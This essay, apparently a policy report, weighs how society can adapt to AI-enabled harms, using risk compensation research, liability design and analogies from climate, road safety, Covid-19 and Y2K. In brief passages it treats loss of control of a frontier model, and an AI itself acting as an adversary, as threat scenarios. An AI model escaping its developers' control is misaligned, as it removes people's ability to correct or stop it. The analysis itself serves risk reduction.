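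Officials drew only an indirect connection to AI. Organisations are racing to repair flaws that AI has found, and the repairs can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. That is only one of the five outages, so November's failures are weak evidence that haste is causing failures everywhere, but they are still a reason not to treat every day of delay as waste. Hospitals have to test an update before they put it on a ventilator, and trying it on a few machines first is much safer than installing it on all of them overnight.

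### Does AI speed up defence as much as attack?

AI has greatly shortened the work of writing software. In 2026 Claude, supervised by the programmer Jarred Sumner, moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the safer language Rust in 11 days (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of that work with a team's support and spent about $120,000 on AI. The engineer thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

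A defender could use the same methods to replace fragile software instead of patching it forever. But Bun and GitHub's agent belong to organisations that control the code and can release a new version when they like. New software for an infusion pump has to be tested on the pump, may need a regulator's approval, and can only be installed when nurses can spare the machine.

Suppose writing and checking the fix takes two of a hospital's 16 months, and approval, scheduling and installation take the other 14. If AI made the writing and checking instant, T would still be 14 months. An attacker who works entirely online has fewer such steps. AI therefore probably speeds up attacks on such equipment more than it speeds up defence, even if both sides have the same model.

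AI can help with some of the slow steps. An AI agent could keep an inventory of a hospital's machines, for instance, or draft the paperwork for a regulator. Managers can also change rules that nobody has questioned for years. But AI can't by itself give a rural clinic the money for new equipment or persuade a surgeon to postpone an operation.

Some people hope that defenders with this year's model will always beat attackers with last year's. Toner thinks this may work in some cases, but someone first has to build the newer model into products that hospitals and utilities already use. That work takes time, so she sees this approach as one way to use the buffer, not a substitute for it.

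### Which threats leave enough time?

A delay of about six months is probably enough to adapt to attacks on well-maintained software. Firefox's developers made good use of a shorter delay. Six months can also be enough for simple changes in procedure that may take only weeks, such as a bank starting to call customers back before large transfers.

Hospitals, small utilities and volunteer-run software projects do not have enough time to adapt at today's speed. They would need nearly a year's warning on top of the delay, and they seem to have had much less with the spring 2026 models. A few more months of restricted access would help, but cutting installation from 16 months to four would help more, and would also protect against every later model. Until then, isolating old machines and keeping a paper fallback offer protection even when the flaw is unknown.

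Large technology companies may finish replacing their encryption before others can exploit the new weakness. Many smaller organisations probably won't, if they keep to a timetable that runs to 2035. How much this matters depends on how hard the attack is to rediscover.

The buffer for biological attacks began some time ago. OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year because they couldn't rule this out in testing. By 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was only a few months behind the leaders on biological tasks and refused none of the risky ones in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A model that does well on such tests may still not help someone make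 a weapon, and an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which gives defenders some extra time. With a warning, defenders can put masks, disease monitoring and DNA screening in place beforehand, but a vaccine can come only after the outbreak begins, and restricting access is worth more here than for software.

For loss of control, D may be zero, because the danger could come from the first sufficiently capable model, inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a copy. That would leave only the warning time for preparing defences, which would have to be in place before the model was ready.

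## Does preparing for harm weaken efforts to prevent it?

Building defences before a dangerous AI model exists could make people less willing to prevent the danger. Some reduction in prevention would be reasonable, because good backups make an attack less damaging. But people may cut prevention by more than the extra protection justifies.

People who feel protected may take more risks. Companies and governments that expect a rescue may take less care. Voters who hear about ways to cope with a danger may lose interest in stopping it. Writers often treat these as one claim, but the evidence that expected rescues reduce care is much stronger than the evidence that voters lose interest.

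### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The best-known evidence that protection encourages risk-taking comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied the first American car safety rules, dating from 1966. The rules required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, but Peltzman found almost no net reduction in deaths. Fewer people seemed to die inside cars, but more pedestrians died and drivers had more non-fatal accidents. When people respond to protection by taking more risks, economists call it *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect.

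Others soon disputed the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some careless driving but much larger gains from the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no effect. But *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) again found a large effect, though the estimate was imprecise. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work". He still defends the basic idea and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

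Seat-belt laws provide a better test because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt can't protect these people, so their deaths should increase if belts make drivers careless.

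States where more drivers wear seat belts do have more deaths among people outside cars, but this may be because people buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced, the link disappeared. In one of their estimates, 10% more belt use would prevent about 450 deaths a year inside cars. The margin of error allows for up to 100 extra deaths outside them, so some risk compensation is possible, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

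In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of their estimates show no increase in deaths outside cars. A few show an increase, mainly those that give populous states more weight, so the question is not fully settled.

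People do sometimes take more risks when they have some protection. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans spent 11–24 fewer minutes a day at home, and went to restaurants more often, after local orders to wear masks. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether this outweighed the protection from the masks. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* (2023) found that this closer contact offset at most part of a mask's protection.

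The example closest to complete risk compensation comes from motor racing. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers can use extra safety to drive faster and win, while commuters gain little from arriving two minutes earlier. Risk compensation is therefore probably greatest where people compete and taking risks helps them win. AI developers racing to release the best model may resemble racing drivers more than commuters.

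### What happens when someone else pays?

American crop insurance is a good place to study the effect of expected rescues because the government pays much of the premium and researchers can measure the harvest. Annan and Schlenker (2015), in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, compared US counties from 1989 to 2013, when the subsidy rose from 20% to 60% of the premium. They found that extreme heat damaged insured maize and soybeans significantly more than uninsured crops, a difference that moral hazard would explain.

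Data from individual farms show the same pattern. In *Does crop insurance influence crop yield impacts of warming temperatures?*, Regmi, Tack and Featherstone studied Kansas farms and found that unirrigated maize was 38% more sensitive to extreme heat when insured. In their warming scenario, maize yields fall by 16.7% with insurance and 11.8% without it. The gap is smaller for wheat, with declines of 6.0% and 4.4%.

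These comparisons may overstate the effect of insurance. Farmers with vulnerable land have more reason to insure it, so some of the difference may have existed before they bought a policy. Even so, the farm and county results both fit the theory that cheap cover discourages self-insurance.

Flood insurance and disaster aid can also discourage prevention. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $200,000 of damage, so a fair premium is $2,000. The owner could halve the expected damage by spending $700 a year on flood-proofing, which would cut the premium by $1,000. If the government pays 60% of the premium, flood-proofing saves the owner only $400 a year and is no longer worth the $700.

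Government aid can also discourage people from buying insurance. For a property owner with a 1% chance of losing $200,000 in a flood, the fair price of full insurance is $2,000. But if the owner expects the government to give uninsured victims $50,000, the policy adds only $150,000 to what the owner would receive anyway. The fair price of that extra $150,000 is $1,500, but the policy still costs $2,000. The owner may sensibly decide not to buy it, and would then bear $150,000 of losses after a flood.

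*Resources*, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, likewise blames disaster aid, public infrastructure and underpriced insurance for building in dangerous places, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. It also blames poor information about risk, so ending disaster aid would not by itself make people prepare properly.

### Does talking about adaptation reduce support for prevention?

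Many environmentalists once avoided discussing adaptation to climate change because they feared it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015). In the first, participants read a news article that described an irrigation technology as a way to cut emissions, as protection against drought, or simply as more efficient, depending on the version. Reading about drought protection did not reduce support for cutting emissions. It made political moderates more concerned about climate change, but this result did not recur in the second experiment.

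Most later research has concerned geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. This should be a harder test, since geoengineering sounds more like a complete solution than irrigation does. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults for *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017). Reading about some ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly lowered support for cutting emissions. However, four members of the same team found no such effect in 2022, when they compared people who had read about carbon dioxide removal with people who had read about climate change more generally.

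*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports one of the most careful experiments. The researchers told 2,284 Americans only that the study concerned current topics. Each person read three texts, one of which was about reflecting sunlight, ordinary ways to limit climate change, or racism, depending on the group. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities, open links to climate petitions and say whether they supported a carbon tax. Reading about reflecting sunlight had no significant effect on any of these, and further tests indicated that any effect was too small to matter much. The sums were tiny, at most 45 pence each, but the experiment measured actions as well as stated opinions.

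In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner report a much larger test using Facebook advertisements for an American environmental group. Across about 340,000 observations, mentioning geoengineering made people neither more nor less likely to follow the group's page or sign up for its newsletter. The exceptions involved extreme messages, such as calling geoengineering an oil-industry excuse. Following a page is weak evidence of someone's views on emissions, but a large effect would probably have shown up in so many observations.

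How people hear about a solution may matter more than whether they hear about it. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite an American experiment in which reading about geoengineering did lower support for cutting emissions, and the size of the drop depended on how geoengineering was described. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) also warn that stressing damage close to home may lead people to prefer adaptation to prevention. An AI campaign focused mainly on fraud against people's own bank accounts might likewise create more demand for better banks than for safer models.

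Politicians may worry more than they need to that preparing for harm will weaken prevention. In a game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens did not neglect prevention when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers partly expected them to. Officials who make the same mistake might hold back a useful defence.

Participants in these experiments only read briefly about adaptation measures such as sea walls, so the results don't show what happens after people have lived with successful adaptation for years. Prevention and adaptation also compete for money and legislators' time, even if voters support both.

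### Who takes the risk from AI?

A seat belt protects the same person who decides how fast to drive. With AI, developers decide how much care to take, while hospitals, banks and the public need most of the protection. A hospital that prepares paper forms in case its computers fail gives a developer no direct reason to be careless. It could still do so indirectly if the developer has to pay for the damage its models cause, because the hospital's preparation could reduce that bill.

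Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage. It can halve that chance by spending $4 million a year on a safety measure. In the table, the developer is liable for all damage that the state doesn't pay for.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer from the safety measure | Does it buy the measure? | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
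| No backups and no rescue | $5 million | Yes | $5 million |
| Hospitals' backups cut the damage to $600 million | $3 million | No | $6 million |
| The state pays $400 million of the damage | $3 million | No | $10 million |

Backups and a rescue reduce the developer's care equally, but only the backups reduce the damage from an accident. With backups, expected damage rises from $5 million to $6 million, but the developer saves $4 million on safety. Society is better off overall if the backups cost less than $3 million a year and money can fully compensate for the harm. If the harm includes deaths, that saving is a poor reason to accept more accidents. The rescue brings no overall gain, because it doubles expected damage to $10 million and saves the developer the same $4 million.

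If the developer is not liable at all, it never buys the safety measure, so the backups cut expected damage from $10 million to $6 million without making the developer any less careful. Fear of risk compensation is therefore a weak reason to leave hospitals unprepared, especially where AI developers pay for little of the harm they cause. Promising to pay developers' bills, as a free government backstop does, is much more likely to do harm.

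Risk compensation is more plausible among organisations that use AI. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, insured firms adopted more AI and had larger total losses. Similarly, a hospital with good backups might give AI agents access to more of its systems. This may be worthwhile if the agents are useful, but patients may suffer from a decision that the hospital made when it felt safe.

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether learning about defences against AI changes people's support for limits on AI. Researchers could test this by copying Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's design. One group would read about dangerous AI and ways to withstand it, another only about dangerous AI, and a third about something else. All three could then donate to groups that campaign for stricter rules. An experiment on voters would still leave out the people with the most influence. A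 company that sells AI might cite its spending on public defences as an argument against regulation, and the experiment would not show whether legislators were convinced.

### Protecting people without rewarding carelessness

Governments can help people afford insurance without hiding the price of risk. In the flood example, a 60% subsidy is worth $1,200 a year. If the government instead gave the owner $1,200 in cash and let the insurer charge the full $2,000, flood-proofing would again save $1,000 in premiums and be worth its $700 cost. A rural hospital could likewise receive a fixed grant towards cyber insurance and keep the whole discount for better security, provided insurers could recognise better security.

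A deductible gives an AI developer a reason to prevent accidents but little reason to limit their size. With a $1 billion deductible, the developer pays the same for a $2 billion accident as for a $20 billion one. Requiring the developer to also pay a share of the losses above the deductible would help, as long as it had enough money to pay.

Conditions on aid are hard to enforce after a disaster, when governments tend to pay anyway. Governments can more easily attach conditions to money they give hospitals beforehand, for example by paying for backups only if staff test them every year. After an attack, they could at least let hospitals spend recovery money on safer software instead of restoring the system that failed. Similarly, California's legislature considered letting people whose homes had burned down use their insurance money to buy elsewhere.

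Governments could also make developers pay for public defences. A charge based on what a model can do would be better than a flat annual fee, which has the same weakness as a flat insurance premium. For instance, a developer whose model can find flaws in hospital software might have to pay to repair them before releasing it. A less dangerous model would then be cheaper to release. If the developer also had to pay for any remaining damage, it would bear all three costs in the basic economic model and have a reason to choose the combination of prevention and adaptation with the lowest total cost.

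Someone other than the developer would have to decide which fixes were necessary and check that hospitals had installed them. Otherwise the developer could pay for the cheapest fixes and announce that the public was safe. For irreparable harm, governments would still need safety rules that do not loosen as backups improve.

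## Do lessons from climate, road safety and other risks carry over to AI?

Societies have learned to manage other dangers, and hopes that they can adapt to AI rest largely on that record. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites the fall in road deaths. These successes are real, but they are a guide to AI only if whatever reduced those harms would also reduce harms from AI.

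### Air conditioning and deaths from heat

Hot days kill far fewer Americans than they once did. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2015) matched monthly deaths in each state with daily temperatures from 1900 to 2004. The effect of a day averaging above 80°F (27°C) on deaths fell by about 70%, almost entirely after 1960. This decline prevented about 14,000 deaths a year. In the published version, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) put the fall at 75%. Home air conditioning explains essentially all of the decline, while electricity supply and the number of doctors made no measurable difference.

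Households mostly paid for air conditioning themselves, and an air conditioner raised a home's electricity use by about 12%. Air conditioning didn't spread at random, so states that adopted it early may have differed in other ways. But it had no effect on deaths on cooler days or in road accidents, and it protected people over 65 the most, as one would expect if cooling itself saved lives.

A more recent Yale study of nearly 30 million deaths found that home cooling prevented over 5,260 deaths a year in the US between 2010 and 2020, cutting deaths from heat by more than half (Peseckyte, 2026, *Air conditioners save thousands of lives every year in the US*). The researchers measured electricity use instead of air conditioner ownership because some poorer households leave theirs off to save money for food.

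Even so, *Heat- and Cold-Related Mortality Burden in the US From 2000 to 2020* (Chu, Dubrow and Chen, 2025) found that the burden of heat deaths in the US was 53% higher in the 2010s than in the previous decade. Worldwide, air conditioning may save 114,000 lives a year (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Cooling for health*), but heat still kills about 546,000 people a year (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade*). The places that suffer most from heat are the least likely to get more electricity for cooling (Eos, *A changing climate will lead to more AC in wealthier countries*, 2026).

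Private adaptation has worked less well in some other areas. *Adaptation to Climate Change* (Carleton, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), a review of dozens of studies, finds that American maize farmers have done little to reduce their losses from heat. One worldwide study in the review estimates that adaptation made in advance will reduce deaths from climate change by 30%, a benefit equivalent to a 19% reduction after subtracting what people spend on it.

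The review lists several barriers that stop people from protecting themselves. People may not know about the risk or may be mistaken about it, and they may be unable to borrow or buy suitable insurance. Trade barriers can keep workers and firms in vulnerable industries. Sea walls require collective action, and air conditioning harms others by adding to emissions.

Removing one barrier may not be enough. Waldinger and Wintersteller (2025), in *Adaptation as Investment*, describe Tanzanian rice farmers who used more fertiliser only when they received both a voucher to pay for it and advice. A rural hospital may likewise need money as well as a warning. Carleton and colleagues also cite a programme in Bangladesh that guaranteed farmers a loan if a flood came, which led them to invest more in their farms beforehand.

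Most of the climate adaptation spending that researchers can trace is public. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found $64 billion of it in 2024, of which only $3.8 billion (6%) was private. They warn that they can track only some private spending, and a family's air conditioner would probably not be counted. The true public share is therefore below 94%, by an unknown amount.

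Spending on adaptation can lag far behind spending on prevention. In the same count, adaptation received about 3% of the $2 trillion that Abraham and colleagues tracked, and nearly all the rest went to cutting emissions. Bernardi and colleagues cite a much higher share, 27%, from the OECD, whose figures mainly cover money going from richer countries to developing ones.

### How driving became safer

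In 1921 about 24 Americans died on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate had already fallen to 5.5 by 1966, when Congress passed the first federal car safety law. In 2025 it was 1.10, the second lowest since current records began in 1975, and 36,640 people died (NHTSA, the US road safety agency, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). At the 1966 rate, the same amount of driving would have killed about 183,000 people.

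Federal rules can't explain the fall before 1966, which presumably came from better roads, more experienced drivers and better medical care. The rules probably explain much of the fall since then. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Car buyers paid for the equipment. NHTSA estimated that meeting its standards cost $839 for an average 2001 car.

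Putting seat belts in cars did little good until people wore them. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about 14% of drivers were using them in 1983. New York passed the first state law requiring their use in 1984, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear them. The research on risk-taking found that any extra carelessness among belted drivers was too small to cancel the benefit.

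Drivers over today's usual alcohol limit were involved in 48% of American road deaths in 1982 and about 30% in 2023. Lower alcohol limits, a higher drinking age and police checks all helped, but so did campaigns against drink-driving and an ageing population. Their effects are hard to separate.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats the history of road safety as a success for adaptation, although it also mentions technical changes. But airbags and crumple zones changed the car. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that developers must build safer models, which is prevention. Speed limits and drink-driving laws are closer to adaptation because they change how people drive rather than the car. Road safety is therefore better evidence for combining prevention and adaptation than for relying on adaptation alone.

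People outside the car have fared less consistently. Pedestrian deaths on British roads fell from about 3,000 a year around 1970 to about 400 in recent years, but in the United States they rose by more than three-quarters between 2009 and 2023. Drivers who buy heavier vehicles are better protected, but much of the added danger falls on pedestrians.

Smoking is a useful comparison because the tobacco industry fought back. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but manufacturers spent decades disputing the evidence and selling "light" cigarettes that were no safer. Nearly half of British adults still smoked in 1974. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces helped reduce that to about one in eight by 2023, but taking 50 years to adapt to AI would be far too slow.

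### Caution, orders and vaccines during Covid-19

In the spring of 2020, Americans' visits to shops and restaurants fell by about 60%. Goolsbee and Syverson's *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020) used phone location data to compare businesses in the same area that were under different local lockdown orders. The orders accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall, which suggests that most people stayed away by choice.

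This is strong evidence that people can protect themselves quickly once they notice a danger. It may understate the effect of government orders, because an order in one state could frighten people in another. Private caution also leaves an externality, because a healthy 25-year-old who considers only their own risk will take less care than would be best for the people they might infect.

Vaccines needed public money much more. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. It also paid some companies for development and factories before their trials had finished, accepting that some vaccines would fail or arrive late. Novavax received a $1.6 billion contract in July 2020, but Americans could not get its vaccine until July 2022.

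Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that a course of vaccine was worth more than $5,800 to the world on average. Manufacturers charged between $6 and $40, so a company deciding how large a factory to build would have ignored nearly all of the benefit.

Watson and colleagues (2022) used a model of the pandemic to estimate that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if the estimate includes deaths that official counts missed. The estimates are this high even though low-income countries waited a long time for doses.

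### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers understood the flaw and knew how to fix it. They had to find every date in a program, rewrite the code or replace the system, and test the result before 1 January 2000.

The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that the country would spend about $100 billion on fixing the Year 2000 computer bug between 1995 and 2001. The federal government's own repairs cost over $8 billion, so businesses and local governments paid most of the cost. The consultancy Gartner estimated worldwide spending at $300–600 billion. Insurers began excluding the bug from coverage, much as they are now doing for AI, and in 2004 an appeals court ruled that insurers did not have to reimburse the telephone company GTE for its repairs.

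Governments mostly encouraged companies to fix the Y2K bug themselves. A 1998 American law, for example, gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared information about the bug. This resembles CSIS's proposal to protect companies that report AI incidents.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the money spent preparing computers for the date was well spent. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it was wasted, because countries and small organisations that had prepared far less also escaped serious trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs that foreign software companies had already made. No country left all its critical systems unrepaired, so there is no proper comparison.

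Both sides may be partly right. A school could wait for its library catalogue to fail and repair it the following week, but a bank or a power company could not safely do that. Some failures were also hard to notice. A hospital computer in Sheffield that estimated the risk of Down's syndrome began to miscalculate mothers' ages in January 2000 and gave 154 pregnant women wrong results before staff found the fault in May.

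### How the risks compare

The table sets these four cases beside nuclear power, terrorism, cybercrime and advanced AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | Past data | Speed of change | Are losses independent? | Does an adversary respond? | Can people recover? | Who controls the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | More than a century of measurements | Decades | No, a heatwave hits a whole region | No | From many losses, but not from deaths or extinct species | Billions of emitters |
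| Road accidents | Millions of crashes | Decades | Mostly | Rarely | Usually, except from deaths and severe injuries | Carmakers, drivers and road authorities |
| Covid-19 | Little at first, plenty within months | Weeks | No | The virus evolves but does not plan | Economies largely did | Nobody, once it had spread |
| Year 2000 bug | No earlier case, but engineers could run tests | Fixed date | No, failures were due on one day | No | Usually within days | Owners and suppliers of software |
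| Nuclear power | A few serious accidents | Slow | Mostly, because accidents happen at one site | Rarely | Over decades | Licensed operators |
| Terrorism | Few large attacks | Irregular | Not in a coordinated campaign | Yes | Usually, at great cost | Scattered groups |
| Cybercrime | Many incidents, but they date quickly | Months | Only partly, because victims share software | Yes | Usually, with good backups | Many criminals; software makers control repairs |
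| Advanced AI | Little, and it dates quickly | Months | Ordinary errors mostly are; failures of shared models are not | Yes for misuse, and perhaps the AI itself | From fraud, but not from extinction | A few developers at the frontier; nobody for released open-weight models |

The barriers to climate adaptation probably carry over well to AI. Small clinics lack money and information, just as many farmers do, and much of the benefit of their precautions goes to others. But climate change is slow, and scientists can measure it with thermometers. Air conditioning spread over decades and works as well against today's heat as it did against the heat of 1960. Dangerous AI capabilities can spread within months, and attackers can study a popular security product until they find a way round it.

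Road safety is a good guide to ordinary AI mistakes, such as an assistant recording the wrong dose, because these mistakes, like road accidents, happen often and mostly separately. It is a weaker guide to criminal misuse, because criminals change their methods once a defence starts to work, while a lesson from a crash in 1970 was still useful in 1990. A fault in a shared model could also cause failures in thousands of places on the same day, whereas few road accidents share a cause in this way.

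Covid-19 is closer to AI in its speed and in how far one person's carelessness could harm others. The case for paying early for shared defences carries over, especially for security tools that many organisations need but few can afford. But vaccine makers had a target as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence, and nobody can prepare such an exact defence against an attack method no one has thought of yet. Unlike the virus, the leading AI models belong to a few companies, which could help pay for defences.

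Of all the adaptations to AI, the move to new encryption most resembles the Year 2000 repairs. The replacements exist, but unlike then, organisations do not know their deadline. An attacker who learned to break the old encryption would also have good reason to keep it secret, whereas many date failures would have been obvious within hours. Most other dangers from AI have no known date or repair.

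Nuclear power, like AI, carries a risk of rare but enormous accidents, but reactors can't be downloaded the way AI models can. Terrorism involves an opponent who looks for weak targets, but it is little help in understanding accidents. Cybercrime is the most similar to misuse of AI, and the two increasingly overlap. It is a poor guide to loss of control, because most criminals want money and need their victims to survive and pay.

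AI differs from nearly all of these risks because advances in AI can improve defences as well as attacks, which favours adaptation. Mozilla's rapid repairs to Firefox showed this. Hotter summers, by contrast, do not make air conditioners better. Vaccines made from weakened viruses are a partial precedent. The advantage is smallest where installation causes the delay, as with hospital equipment, and it disappears if people can no longer trust the AI they rely on for defence.

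### The societies that are missing from the record

Writers who want to show that adaptation works tend to choose cases in which it did. Antibiotic resistance is a less encouraging case. Bacteria evolve in response to each drug, companies have little incentive to develop new ones, and one widely cited study attributed 1.27 million deaths to resistant infections in 2019. A fair sample of past risks would include failures like this, as well as dangers that societies dealt with mainly by prevention, such as asbestos, which many countries banned.

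A harder problem is that people can only look back on risks that humanity survived. Suppose many civilisations each face ten new dangers, and each danger has a 10% chance of destroying them. About 35% of the civilisations would survive all ten. Historians in each surviving civilisation would find ten successes out of ten. They could not tell from that record whether each danger had carried a risk of 10% or only 0.1%, because survivors would see the same record in both cases.

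Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a related effect, the "anthropic shadow", in a 2010 paper of that name, which they argue also hides some disasters short of extinction. If a kind of disaster often leads to extinction, survivors will tend to find fewer examples in their recent past than the true risk would suggest. Counting near misses, such as false alarms of nuclear attack, therefore helps but may still lead us to underestimate the risk.

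The problem is much smaller for harms that leave most people alive. Survivors can count deaths from heat, crashes and infections, and compare countries that prepared with those that did not. Past adaptation is therefore much better evidence about AI-enabled fraud or attacks on hospitals than about a catastrophe that nobody would survive to study.
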